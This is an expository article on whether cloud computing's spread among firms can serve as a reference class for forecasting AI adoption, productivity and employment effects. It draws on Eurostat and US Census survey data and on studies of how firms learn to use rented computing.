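# Cloud computing adoption as a guide to AI's effects on productivity and jobs

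## Cloud computing, AI and forecasting from a past technology

Cloud computing is computing power, storage or software that a firm rents over the internet and pays for by use or by subscription. It began spreading through firms in about 2006, and economists have measured how fast it spread, what it did for the firms that bought it and what happened to their workers. Artificial intelligence (AI), especially language models that write text and code, is now spreading through the same firms, but nobody yet has data on it covering a comparable period. One way to forecast AI's effects on productivity and jobs is to start from cloud's effects and adjust from there. Whether this works depends on what kind of technology cloud was, which effects one wants to forecast, and how much one can learn about a new technology from a single past one.

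### What firms rent

The usual definition of cloud computing comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) lists five characteristics. Customers obtain computing capacity without dealing with the provider's staff, reach it over a network from ordinary devices, and share a pool of machines with other customers. They can increase or reduce their capacity at short notice. The provider meters their use and typically charges by the amount.

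Cloud services come in three forms, which differ in how much the provider runs. With infrastructure as a service, the firm rents processing and storage and installs its own operating systems and programs. With platform as a service, the provider also runs the operating system and supplies the programming tools, and the firm brings only its applications. With software as a service, the firm just uses the provider's application, such as web-based email.

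Mell and Grance's definition of cloud computing also includes "private clouds", which a single organisation may own and run on its own premises. An organisation that does this still has to buy the servers, so the economics hardly change. *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth* (DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, 2020) describes cloud more narrowly, as a service from third-party providers, which is the relevant sense here.

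Cloud computing's economic effect comes mostly from turning fixed costs into variable ones. A firm that owns its servers has to buy enough for its busiest hour, and it pays for them even if that demand never comes. *Amazon EC2 Beta*, the 2006 post that launched Amazon Web Services' (AWS) rented servers, offered a virtual machine for 10 cents an hour. It quoted a user who analysed brain scans and needed 15 to 20 machines for a couple of hours every few weeks. Using twenty machines for two hours every three weeks comes to about 700 machine-hours a year, which would cost about $70, far less than buying twenty servers.

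That example is extreme, and it comes from a seller. DeStefano and colleagues found that UK firms that adopted the cloud did move away from fixed IT costs, but mostly by investing less in their own equipment. Their variable IT spending changed little. The researchers expected the shift to matter most to young firms, which have no credit history and cannot be sure of demand. The benefits are less clear for an established firm with years of its own software to move.

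### A short history

AWS's *Our Origins* traces the business to Amazon.com's own trouble with computing equipment, which was hard and expensive to set up and manage and distracted its engineers. AWS launched its storage service, S3, on 14 March 2006 at 15 cents per gigabyte, and the price is now slightly over 2 cents, according to AWS's *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what's next* (2026). EC2, which rents out servers, followed a few months later with one type of server in one region. AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2* (2026) puts the present range at more than 1,200 types in 39 regions.

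DeStefano and colleagues report that competitors entered the cloud market from 2010 and prices fell considerably. They name Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud Platform among the largest providers. By 2016, 30% of firms in OECD countries used cloud services. *Explosive Growth and Plummeting Prices in the Cloud* (2018), a National Bureau of Economic Research digest of work by David Byrne, Carol Corrado and Daniel Sichel, reports that prices for basic cloud services fell by at least 10% a year from 2014 to 2016. Revenue from web services grew by 70% in 2015 and 55% in 2016.

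Cloud computing spread while it was getting much cheaper, so anyone who uses its speed of adoption to forecast AI's also assumes, usually without saying so, that AI's price will fall in a similar way. Estimates of how fast cloud spread also depend partly on which service is counted as the first, since web-based email fits the NIST definition and was common well before 2006.

### Why compare AI with it

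Cloud computing is an appealing comparison for AI because it is recent and digital. The firms that bought it had managers and IT departments much like those of firms today. Firms buy both cloud and AI by subscription or metered use, often from the same companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. AWS notes that Amazon's AI services, Bedrock and SageMaker, ultimately run on EC2 capacity.

Survey data also let analysts compare AI with cloud more closely than is possible with, say, electric motors. Britain's Office for National Statistics asked firms about seven uses of cloud in its E-commerce Survey in 2013 and 2015, and statistical offices that asked about cloud have since added questions about AI, sometimes in the same questionnaire.

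### What there is to forecast

"AI's effect on the economy" is too vague to forecast. It breaks up into four quantities:

1. the speed of adoption, meaning how the share of firms that use AI changes from year to year;
2. the effect on the firms that adopt;
3. the effect on whole industries and the national economy;
4. the effect on jobs.

Adoption of a new technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve, with a few firms adopting at first, many more within a few years, and a small number later. The standard formula is the logistic curve. If p is the adoption rate, the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by the same amount every year. At adoption rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, the log-odds are about −2.2, 0 and 2.2, so a technology that takes five years to go from 10% to 50% of firms needs another five to reach 90%. On the same curve, going from 2% to 10% takes almost four years, so early adoption looks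 slow even when nothing is holding it back. This form of the formula assumes that every firm eventually adopts. If the ceiling is lower, the curve flattens sooner, and it is very hard to estimate the ceiling from early data.

Economists use two measures of productivity to study the effect on adopting firms. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. If ten bakers make 1,000 loaves a day, their labour productivity is 100 loaves each. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all measured inputs, including capital and labour. If the bakery buys a second oven and the same ten bakers now make 1,200 loaves, labour productivity has risen by 20%, but TFP has risen by less, or not at all, because the oven is also an input. Cloud computing makes TFP hard to measure because firms replace their own servers, which count as capital, with a monthly bill. DeStefano and colleagues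 lacked comprehensive capital data, so they could not analyse TFP.

Selection is another problem, because firms that adopt a technology already differ from those that do not. A well-run firm may move to the cloud early and would have grown anyway, so in a plain comparison of adopters with other firms, the effect of good management would look like an effect of the cloud. To get around this, DeStefano and colleagues used the date when fast fibre broadband reached a firm's postcode and the length of cable from there to the telephone exchange. Both affected whether a firm could use cloud services well, and the firms in the sample had chosen their locations before the fibre programme began.

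Multiplying the share of workers at adopting firms by those firms' productivity gain does not reliably give the effect on the whole economy. Suppose that firms with 30% of all workers adopt a technology, and that each produces 5% more per worker. Multiplying gives a 1.5% gain for the economy. That is too high if the adopters took their extra sales from rivals, and too low if adopters pass on their gains to suppliers and customers or if other firms copy their methods. It could be far too low for a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most industries can use, that keeps improving, and that leads its users to further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, since factories eventually changed their whole layout around it. The effect on jobs has to be estimated separately, because a firm that needs fewer workers for each unit of output may sell so much more that it hires.

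### The outside view

The underlying method is reference-class forecasting, which uses the known outcomes of a set of past cases, the reference class, to forecast a new one. It goes back to the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, whose *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) distinguished what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what they know about how similar cases turned out. People rely on the first and neglect the second, even when they know little about the case. As a remedy, Kahneman and Tversky proposed an "external approach", which later writers call the outside view. To predict how long a project will take, for example, a forecaster asks how long such projects usually take rather than what could go wrong with this one.

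*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members, including an expert on curricula, guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months. The expert knew how earlier teams had fared but didn't mention it until a colleague asked. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

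Kahneman and Tversky also gave a rule for combining the two kinds of knowledge:

forecast = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between the forecaster's past estimates and what happened. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000. Suppose the publisher can pick the better-selling of two manuscripts 80% of the time. A rough value for ρ is then 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the forecast should be 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. The range around the forecast shrinks much less than most people expect. Under standard assumptions, its width is the width of the range for the whole class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.4 narrows it by only 8%. Kahneman and Tversky offered this method as a suggestion that nobody had yet evaluated systematically.

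Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a three-step procedure for large construction projects: choose a class of similar past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project within that distribution. Earlier cost forecasts for rail projects had been off by 44.7% on average. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers and found that the method outperformed conventional estimates in most comparisons. However, it offered little to Iceland's road administration, whose forecasts were already good, and a long case study of a Danish public megaproject found no improvement. More importantly, nearly all the evidence concerns construction. A 2017 review by Prater, Kirytopoulos and Ma, which Cantarelli and colleagues summarise, found no statistically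 validated experiments on the method outside engineering projects. Its record with dams and railways is a reason to try it on the spread of a technology, but does not guarantee that it will work there.

Another difficulty is that Flyvbjerg's second step needs a distribution, and cloud is one technology. Its effects varied between firms, industries and countries, and those distributions are informative, but every observation in them comes from the same technology in the same decade with the same falling prices. For the path of a whole technology, cloud is a reference class with one member. A method from Kahneman and Tversky helps somewhat. They noticed that development projects with nothing else in common become comparable when forecasters look at the percentage overrun instead of the cost. Similarly, "years from 10% to 50% of firms" or "percentage change in output per worker at adopting firms"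 means the same thing for cloud, AI and other business software, so forecasters can add further cases to the class.

The method is also bad at predicting surprises. Flyvbjerg concedes that it may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky answered the first concern by arguing that a fallible forecaster who tries to identify the few exceptional cases will wrongly flag many ordinary ones. This is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, whose errors average out, but a weaker one for AI, where there is only one forecast to make and the exceptional outcome would matter most. The sensible response is probably to move the central estimate toward past outcomes and keep a wide range around it.

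### Which class?

AI belongs to many classes. Like cloud computing, it is a service that firms rent over the internet. It is also business software, a general-purpose technology, and a means of automating tasks. Each class has its own history and would lead to a different forecast. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains that the probability of an event can change with how we classify it. He argues that this problem arises for all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that defines probability by frequencies.

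More data do not eliminate the reference class problem. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce it efficiently when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Forecasting which of ten thousand firms will gain from AI involves many predictions, while forecasting AI's effect on national productivity is an individual case.

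Practitioners have to trade the number of past cases against their similarity to the new one. A publisher could compare a new book with all hardcover novels, but these vary too much, and the same author's earlier books are a closer match but few in number. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in a study of 52 projects that Cantarelli and colleagues discuss, found that matching on more features made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects were left in each class. An analyst who wants a high or a low number can also usually find a class that produces it. One safeguard in the literature is to gather a large pool of cases first and then select from it by criteria set in advance. Another is to give more weight to the cases most similar to the new one.

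How useful cloud computing is as a guide to AI depends on what is being forecast. The way firms buy and pay for a technology plausibly matters a good deal for how fast they adopt it, and cloud and AI look similar in that respect. For jobs, the comparison should rest on which tasks the technology takes over from people, so an analyst could reasonably use cloud to forecast the speed of adoption and a different technology to forecast the effects on jobs. The main doubt about the comparison is that cloud changed how firms pay for computing, while AI does work itself.

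## Measuring how fast each technology spread among firms

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys firms about both cloud computing and AI, so its data allow the most direct comparison of how fast the two spread. American data on AI are more frequent, but the US Census Bureau has changed its question twice.

### Cloud and AI in one European survey

Eurostat's survey covers firms with 10 or more staff. The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade* (2026) reports that 17.8% of them paid for cloud services in 2014 and 52.7% did in 2025, up from 45.3% in 2023. Eurostat's AI series begins later. The share of firms using AI was 7.7% in 2021, 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025.

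Both series count a firm as an adopter if it uses the technology at all. Cloud adoption was mostly hosted email and office software. Of the firms that paid for cloud services in 2025, 85.2% used them for email and 71.7% for office software, but only 28.2% rented computing power to run their own programs. That last group was about 15% of all firms, nineteen years after Amazon began renting out servers. The AI figure also combines very different uses. The most common one, analysing written language, had reached 12% of firms by 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026).

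Large firms lead in adopting both technologies. In 2025, 85% of large businesses bought cloud services, compared with 52% of small and medium-sized ones. For AI use, the shares were 55% and 19%. The gap in log-odds is about 1.65 for both technologies. The match is probably partly luck, but it supports the idea that the same sorts of firm adopt each technology first.

### The pace in log-odds

The share of firms using AI rose by about 6 percentage points a year between 2023 and 2025, nearly twice as fast as the share using cloud, which rose by about 3 points a year between 2014 and 2025. This comparison understates AI's lead because AI was still on the flat early part of its S-curve, while cloud was crossing the steep middle.

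The log-odds of cloud adoption rose from −1.53 (17.8% of firms) to 0.11 (52.7%) in eleven years, or 0.15 a year. The log-odds of AI adoption rose from −2.43 in 2023 to −1.39 in 2025, or 0.52 a year, about three and a half times cloud's pace. Going from 20% to 50% of firms requires a rise of 1.39, which would take AI under three years at its own recent pace and about nine years at cloud's.

In Latvia, AI and paid cloud use grew by similar amounts in percentage points, but AI grew twice as fast in log-odds. *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, 2026) reports that AI use rose by 6.3 points in a year, to 18.5% of firms, and paid cloud use by 6.1 points, to 50.1%. In log-odds, the increases were 0.49 for AI and 0.25 for cloud. An analyst forecasting when AI will reach half of firms should use log-odds, because a forecast in points assumes that adoption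 never speeds up or slows down.

### Testing the result

Cloud's pace was nearly constant, at 0.149 a year from 2014 to 2023 and 0.148 from 2023 to 2025, although three observations are too few to show what happened during the pandemic. AI adoption barely changed between 2021 and 2023, then rose quickly once language models became widely available, so a pace measured from 2023 covers only the fast period. Measuring from 2021 halves the pace to 0.27 and puts 50% adoption about five years away. There is a case for starting in 2023, since the earlier figures mostly describe an older kind of machine learning that firms found harder to use. But analysts should justify their choice of start year, because it changes the estimated time to 50% adoption by more than two years.

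A two-year window is also short, but more recent data can extend it. *Digitalisation in Europe* gives AI figures only up to 2025. Eurostat last updated its cloud data on 11 December 2025, so it will probably publish EU-wide figures for 2026 soon. Some national statistics offices have already published theirs. In Germany, the share of firms using AI rose from 26% to 37%, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland, it rose by 17 percentage points to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

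| Series | Period | Share of firms | Rise in log-odds per year | Years from 20% to 50% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, paid cloud | 2014–2025 | 17.8% to 52.7% | 0.15 | 9.3 |
| EU, AI | 2021–2025 | 7.7% to 20.0% | 0.27 | 5.1 |
| EU, AI | 2023–2025 | 8.1% to 20.0% | 0.52 | 2.7 |
| Germany, AI | 2025–2026 | 26% to 37% | 0.51 | 2.7 |
| Finland, AI | 2025–2026 | 38% to 55% | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Latvia, AI | 2025–2026 | 12.2% to 18.5% | 0.49 | 2.8 |

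AI adoption did not slow in any of the three countries, which include one of the EU's heaviest users of AI and one below the average, though three countries may not represent the whole EU. The EU figure for 2026 should make it easy to tell which hypothesis is right. It should be about 30% if AI keeps its pace, and between 22% and 23% if it has dropped to cloud's pace.

A harder problem is that the cloud series starts eight years after Amazon's launch, so there is no record of how quickly cloud use rose from 8% to 18% of European firms, as AI use has just done. If 1% of firms paid for a cloud service in 2006, the log-odds of adoption rose by 0.38 a year up to 2014, which is not far below AI's pace. If the share was 0.5%, they rose by 0.47 a year. Assuming that cloud spread at the same pace before 2014 as after it gives a 2006 share of 6%, which is conceivable if hosted email counts as cloud.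 At this early stage, AI could therefore have spread anywhere from slightly faster than cloud to more than three times as fast.

The German and Finnish figures partly avoid this problem because they cover adoption levels that the cloud series includes. Germany's rise from 26% to 37% took one year, and would have taken three and a half at the EU's rate of cloud adoption. However, this compares single countries with an average, and cloud adoption rose faster in some countries than in the EU as a whole. In Italy it went from 61.4% to 75.6% between 2023 and 2025, a rise of 0.33 a year in log-odds. At that rate, going from 20% to 50% takes about four years. Bulgaria's cloud adoption in 2025 was only 17.8%, the same as the EU's eleven years earlier. These differences between countries could provide a range for the cloud-based forecast, though they reflect only one technology.

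All of these figures assume that every firm eventually adopts. If only 60% of firms ever adopted AI, going from 20% to 50% would take about four years instead of 2.7, and if the ceiling were below 50%, adoption would never reach that level. The cloud-based forecast hardly changes, because cloud adoption did rise from 20% to 50%, in about nine years, regardless of its eventual ceiling. Extrapolating AI's own trend is therefore more sensitive to this assumption than the cloud-based forecast, even though it uses data on AI itself.

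Average cloud adoption shows no sign of levelling off yet, but adoption in some groups of firms does. Eurostat's headline series leaves out firms with fewer than 10 staff, and *Cloud computing services by size class of enterprise*, DBnomics' copy of Eurostat's data, has figures for them in a few countries. In Sweden, 27.9% of these firms paid for cloud services in 2017 and 32.3% in 2025, slightly below an earlier peak of 34.5%, so their adoption seems to have levelled off at about a third. In Spain, the share was under 12% in 2025. A forecast for all firms based on the adoption curve of firms with 10 or more staff will probably be too high.

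### The American survey and its rewordings

The US Census Bureau estimates AI use among businesses every two weeks through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It splits a sample of 1.2 million businesses into groups of 200,000, so each business answers about once every twelve weeks. The survey covers firms of every size that have employees. Since September 2023 the Bureau has asked whether the business used AI in the previous two weeks, but it has worded the question in three different ways.

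The Census Bureau originally asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". The share saying yes was 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to AI "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17.3%. From 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the new question, the Bureau explains that SI was formerly called AI and gives a new list of examples, including generative tools for marketing and coding. The national share was 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, the last under the old name, then 24.2%, then 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November (Bureau figures reproduced in Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every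 two weeks*).

Joined into one series, these figures show AI use rising from 3.7% to 25.0% in a little over three years, or 0.69 a year in log-odds. But AI use rose from 3.7% to about 10% in two years under the first wording, and from 17.3% to 24.6% in under eleven months under the second, which is about 0.5 a year in each case. Ignoring the change in wording adds more than a third to the apparent speed of AI adoption.

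Some of the November jump could be real growth, since a federal shutdown stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. But six weeks of growth at the usual pace would add only about 0.06 in log-odds, and the jump was about 0.63, so nearly all of it came from the new wording. A single correction factor can't repair the series because the effect differed by industry. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) found that the change raised reported adoption by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, where the broader question counted many firms that use AI in the office but not on the factory floor. The safe procedure is to estimate the pace of adoption separately for each wording.

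The change to "Super Intelligence" has had no such visible effect so far. At a pace of 0.5 a year, the figure for 1 November would have been about 25.3%, and it was 25.0%. The health care figure dropped from 27.6% to 24.6% in the first survey with the new wording, but figures for single sectors are noisy, and two surveys are too few to judge. Even the national figure fell by 1.4 points in a fortnight in early 2026, when the question had not changed.

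Averaging six consecutive surveys, which covers the whole sample once, removes much of that noise. The pace from November 2025 to October 2026 is then 0.48, so the result does not depend on the choice of two end points. Averaging does not correct for the Bureau's yearly change of sample. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two straight lines to the figures under the original wording and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around 25 August 2024. Poleg calls this exploratory, and there are two reasons to discount it. First, the Bureau had started a new sample on 12 August. Second, early in an S-shaped curve, growth in percentage points speeds up even when growth in log-odds is constant. At a constant 0.5 a year in log-odds, adoption grows by 1.8 points a year when the rate is 3.7% and by 4.5 points when it is 10%.

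Apparent slowdowns are equally suspect. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart showing AI use falling at large companies. Willison's update, based on the broader question, shows use at firms with 250 or more employees rising from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

Firms' plans have been a better guide than such fluctuations. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June the actual rate was in line with that, as Allen notes. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Actual use was 21.7% in late June and 25.0% at the start of November. These forecasts cover only six months, but few forecasts of AI adoption have any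 track record.

### Why estimates for the same months run from 18% to 78%

Allen compares three surveys that together give at least five different estimates of the share of American firms or workers using AI at the end of 2025. They are the Census Bureau's survey, a household survey called the Real-Time Population Survey, and the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions executives.

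| Estimate | What it counts | What counts as use | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Firms, each counted once | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Census Bureau, December 2025 |
| 41% | Workers | Generative AI for one's own job | Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 |
| 54% | Firms, weighted by employment | Text generation with language models | Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 |
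| 69% | Firms in the sample, each counted once | Any of seven kinds of technology, including robotics and autonomous vehicles | Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 |
| 78% | Firms, weighted by employment | The same seven kinds | Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 |

Much of the gap between 41% and 54% comes from whether an estimate counts only the workers who use a language model or everyone employed at a firm that uses one. If ten people at a firm of a thousand use a language model, a survey of workers counts ten and an employment-weighted estimate counts all thousand. Weighting by employment raises the figure from 69% to 78% because large firms are more likely to adopt AI. The gap between 54% and 78% comes from the definition of AI, since the higher figure includes firms that use robots or image-processing software but no language model.

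Allen thinks the make-up of the samples and the unit of analysis are probably the biggest reasons for the gap between the executives' answers and the Census Bureau's 18%. Firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of American firms but 27.4% of the executive survey's sample, and they employ 56% of workers. Weighting the Census Bureau's adoption rates for each size of firm by employment gives a rough check. For the surveys up to October 2026, this raises the figure from about 23% to about 34%, which is still less than half of the executives' 78%, even though the Census figure is from almost a year later. The calculation somewhat understates the effect of firm size, because it treats a firm with 300 employees like one with 100,000. But firm size seems to explain only a modest part of the gap, and the rest must come from the question and from who answers it.

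Allen discusses several possible explanations for the gap. The Census Bureau designed its original question to pick up significant use, and businesses may still read it that way. Senior executives may feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI. About one in ten respondents to the Census Bureau's survey answer that they do not know, and the Bureau seems to include them in the total. Dropping them would raise its figure from 18% to about 20%. The executive survey has some support from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which also found 69%, among nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. But the two projects share researchers and methods, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent surveys would be. European surveys show a similar gap. Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI* reports a Eurobarometer survey that put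 use at 42% among small and mid-sized companies, about twice Eurostat's figure, but the survey's question also covered "algorithmic management".

The right measure of adoption depends on its use. A forecaster who plans to multiply adoption by an effect on output per worker needs an employment-weighted rate, while one comparing AI with Eurostat's cloud series needs the share of firms. The surveys' growth rates differ much less than their levels. The household survey's figure rose from 31% to 41% in the year to November 2025, or 0.42 in log-odds, and the Census Bureau's figure rose by about 0.56 in the year to September. For measuring the speed of adoption, using the same survey throughout therefore matters more than which survey is used.

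Estimates near 80% for American firms' use of cloud need the same checks before anyone compares them with the EU's 52.7%. Weighting alone could account for much of the difference, since applying American employment shares to Eurostat's cloud rates for large and smaller firms raises the EU figure to about 70%. The year of the estimate also matters, because at the pace cloud spread in Europe, 50% would become 68% in five years. Comparing an employment-weighted 80% for cloud with the Census Bureau's firm-weighted 25% for AI overstates how much further AI has to go.

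### Counting words in job advertisements and company reports

Researchers can avoid relying on survey wording by searching documents that firms produce for other reasons. They can also track many technologies with the same method, which helps because cloud is only one case.

Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) took this approach furthest in *The diffusion of new technologies*. In the 2023 draft, they searched American patents for phrases that did not exist before 1970 and kept those that Wikipedia associates with a technology. They then found 51 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned at least one of these phrases. Of the 1,286 technologies on their list, 276 came up in at least 100 earnings calls, in which a listed company's executives discuss results with investors. Cloud computing and machine learning are among the most prominent of those 276.

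By this measure, new technologies spread slowly. The geographic concentration of the jobs falls by 18.5% in the first decade after a technology emerges, and at that rate the jobs would take more than 50 years to spread evenly across the country. The skill level of the jobs also falls slowly. In the year a technology emerges, 57.1% of the job advertisements require a college degree, and that share falls by only 0.23 percentage points a year, to about 50% after three decades.

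These results are a reason not to read too much into adoption rates, since a technology can reach most firms while the skilled work on it stays in a few cities. But they do not give the share of firms using a technology, so they cannot replace Eurostat's curve. Job advertisements also show which jobs firms wanted to fill, but not which jobs a technology removed. And employers stop mentioning a technology once everyone uses it, which is why few advertisements for office workers mention electricity.

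In a Reserve Bank of Australia study, *Adoption of Emerging Digital General-purpose Technologies*, Nguyen and Hambur (2023) tracked cloud and AI adoption in the same firms. They searched the annual reports and earnings calls of listed Australian companies for phrases such as "cloud services" and "machine learning", and dated adoption from the first report or call that used them. To avoid false hits, they required at least two mentions and removed pages full of names, which were mostly directors' biographies. In a check of ten documents from each year, every mention reflected real use. The method misses firms that use a technology without reporting it, and mostly picks up substantial projects rather than small changes such as a switch to web-based word processing.

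In 2020, about 10% of the Australian firms reported cloud and 6% reported AI, and in American earnings calls the two were level at 8%. The gap was much wider in Eurostat's survey a year later, which put AI at 7.7% when cloud, judging by its trend, was near 38%. Cloud's lead largely disappears in the first two sources because they count only substantial projects, or perhaps because executives choose what to talk about. Nguyen and Hambur expected executives' choices to distort the figures more as AI became fashionable.

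They also found that the pandemic caused a surge in first mentions of cloud in every sector, after which the rate immediately returned to its earlier level. The pandemic had brought some adoption forward without changing the trend, which is a reason not to fit a curve to two or three exceptional years. By 2022, only about a third of firms had adopted either technology.

Nguyen and Hambur then looked at profits. They compared each firm's return on assets (earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, as a percentage of assets) around the time of adoption with its level two years before, controlling for firm size and industry-wide changes. Across all adopters, profitability changed little. It fell significantly at firms that adopted between 2013 and 2016, but not at those that adopted from 2017 on. Two years after adoption, the later group was doing better than the earlier one by 5.6 percentage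 points, a marginally significant difference (standard error 3.3).

The dip could be an accounting effect, because this measure of profit deducts a monthly cloud bill but not the cost of owned servers. Nguyen and Hambur found broadly the same results with two measures that correct for this. A more serious limitation is that firms chose when to adopt, and the early projects may have been larger or more experimental. The group of early adopters is also small, and cloud adoption accounts for most of the results, so the results are weak evidence about AI by itself.

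Among the later adopters, profitability rose, at least for a while, only at firms with a director who had experience of cloud or AI. The gain came from lower operating costs, with revenue unchanged. In a sample of 215 firms, adopters were also 16 percentage points more likely than similar firms to have advertised for people with these skills. The records of directors date from 2023, so some firms may have appointed the experienced director after the project began. Nguyen and Hambur favor the interpretation that both technologies became easier to adopt profitably, because the products improved or because people who knew how to use them became easier to find.

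## Measuring how long firms take to use the technology well

An adoption rate counts a firm that rents a few mailboxes the same as one that runs its whole business on rented machines. Most European buyers of cloud services are closer to the first, since far more of them pay for email than rent computing power for their own programs. According to EUbusiness' *53pct of EU enterprises used paid cloud services in 2025* (2026), 71.5% of buyers store files in the cloud and 58.2% use cloud finance or accounting software, but only 26.1% develop or test applications there. A firm that moves its email to the cloud needs one less server and some less maintenance, but its staff work much as they did before.

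Firms that run their own programs in the cloud differ in how well they do it, and they improve with practice. Anyone who forecasts productivity from adoption has to allow for the time this improvement takes.

### How much of the rented computing firms need

*Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies* (Brand, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studies over one billion virtual machines that nearly 100,000 firms rented from one large provider between 2017 and 2023. A virtual machine is a part of a physical server that the customer uses like a separate computer. Its size is its number of cores, which process tasks at the same time. The firm pays for as long as it holds the machine, even when the machine is idle.

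Brand and colleagues defined compute productivity as the computing capacity a firm needed, divided by the capacity it paid for. They counted two kinds of waste. An idle machine never uses more than about 10% of its capacity in a week, a level that background processes alone can reach. An overprovisioned machine does work that a similar machine with fewer cores could have handled. They measured peak use rather than average use, so a shop that needs a large machine for its Monday rush does not count as wasteful.

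In their example, machines come with two, four or eight cores, and a firm rents one of each.

| Machine | Core-hours paid for | Cores in use at the peak | Core-hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cores for 10 hours | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 cores for 5 hours | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| 8 cores for 10 hours | 80 | 6 | 80 |
| Total | 120 | | 90 |

The firm should have done without the first machine and replaced the second with a two-core one. The firm needed 90 of its 120 core-hours, so its compute productivity is 75%.

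The average firm scored 60%. Firms at the 90th percentile scored 3.5 times as high as those at the 10th, and industry explained only about 1% of the variation. Much of the difference seems to come from how closely firms monitor their cloud use. On the first day that an abandoned machine was idle, the more efficient half of firms had a 37% chance of shutting it down, compared with 18% for the rest. At weekends, when both groups' workloads fell by almost the same proportion, the more efficient half cut their rented capacity by 75% more.

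### Four years to level off

Firms that started renting in mid-2022 improved their compute productivity by about 33% in their first year. Firms that had started earlier gained 4.1% in their second year, 1.4% in their third and nothing in their fourth. By the end of the fourth year, firms were 44% above their starting level. Compounding the yearly gains gives only 40%, so some of the 44% probably reflects differences between firms that started in different years. The researchers had gaps in their data, so they combined four groups of firms with different starting years to produce the main curve.

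These gains are more useful for forecasting when expressed as levels. A new adopter works at about 69% of its eventual efficiency (1/1.44), and at about 92% after one year. Firms take four years to finish learning, but most of the efficiency they lose while learning is lost in the first year.

Comparing new and experienced cloud users at a single moment is simpler, and it puts firms with four years of experience 51.6% ahead of new ones. This figure is higher than the one from following the same firms over a year, partly because inefficient firms are more likely to leave the cloud, and perhaps because the first firms to adopt were already better at computing. Following the same firms avoids most of this bias, though it still covers only the firms that stayed.

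Brand and colleagues also fitted a standard learning formula, in which the logarithm of productivity rises by 0.169 for each unit of the logarithm of experience, so each doubling of experience raises productivity by 12.4%. The formula allows comparison with other studies, most of which found faster learning. In one, a car plant mastered a new model in eight weeks. Brand and colleagues attribute the slower learning to the organisational changes that cloud requires. The formula extrapolates poorly, however. It predicts a further 26% gain between one year of experience and four, which is two doublings, but the measured gain was about 9%.

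Experience also narrows the differences between firms. Among firms new to the cloud, the 90th percentile was 7.2 times as productive as the 10th, compared with 2.7 times among firms with at least six years' experience. Brand and colleagues still found substantial differences after ten years. Firms that started in the bottom three-fifths more than doubled their productivity in a year on average, while those in the top two-fifths hardly changed. Part of that is chance, since a firm that happened to leave a big machine idle in its first month will look more productive later without having learned anything. This kind of chance cannot explain the 33% gain across all firms.

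### Each division starts again

The data also separate firms into divisions, meaning groups of users who share a billing account. When a new division started using the cloud, its productivity was 34.3% below that of the same firm's experienced divisions. It closed about two-thirds of the gap within a year, much as a new firm would. Nearly all of firms' improvement came from individual divisions getting better, and almost none came from shifting work to the best ones. In an earlier draft, Brand and colleagues explained that the curve for whole firms flattens because new divisions keep joining and pull the average down while older ones continue to improve.

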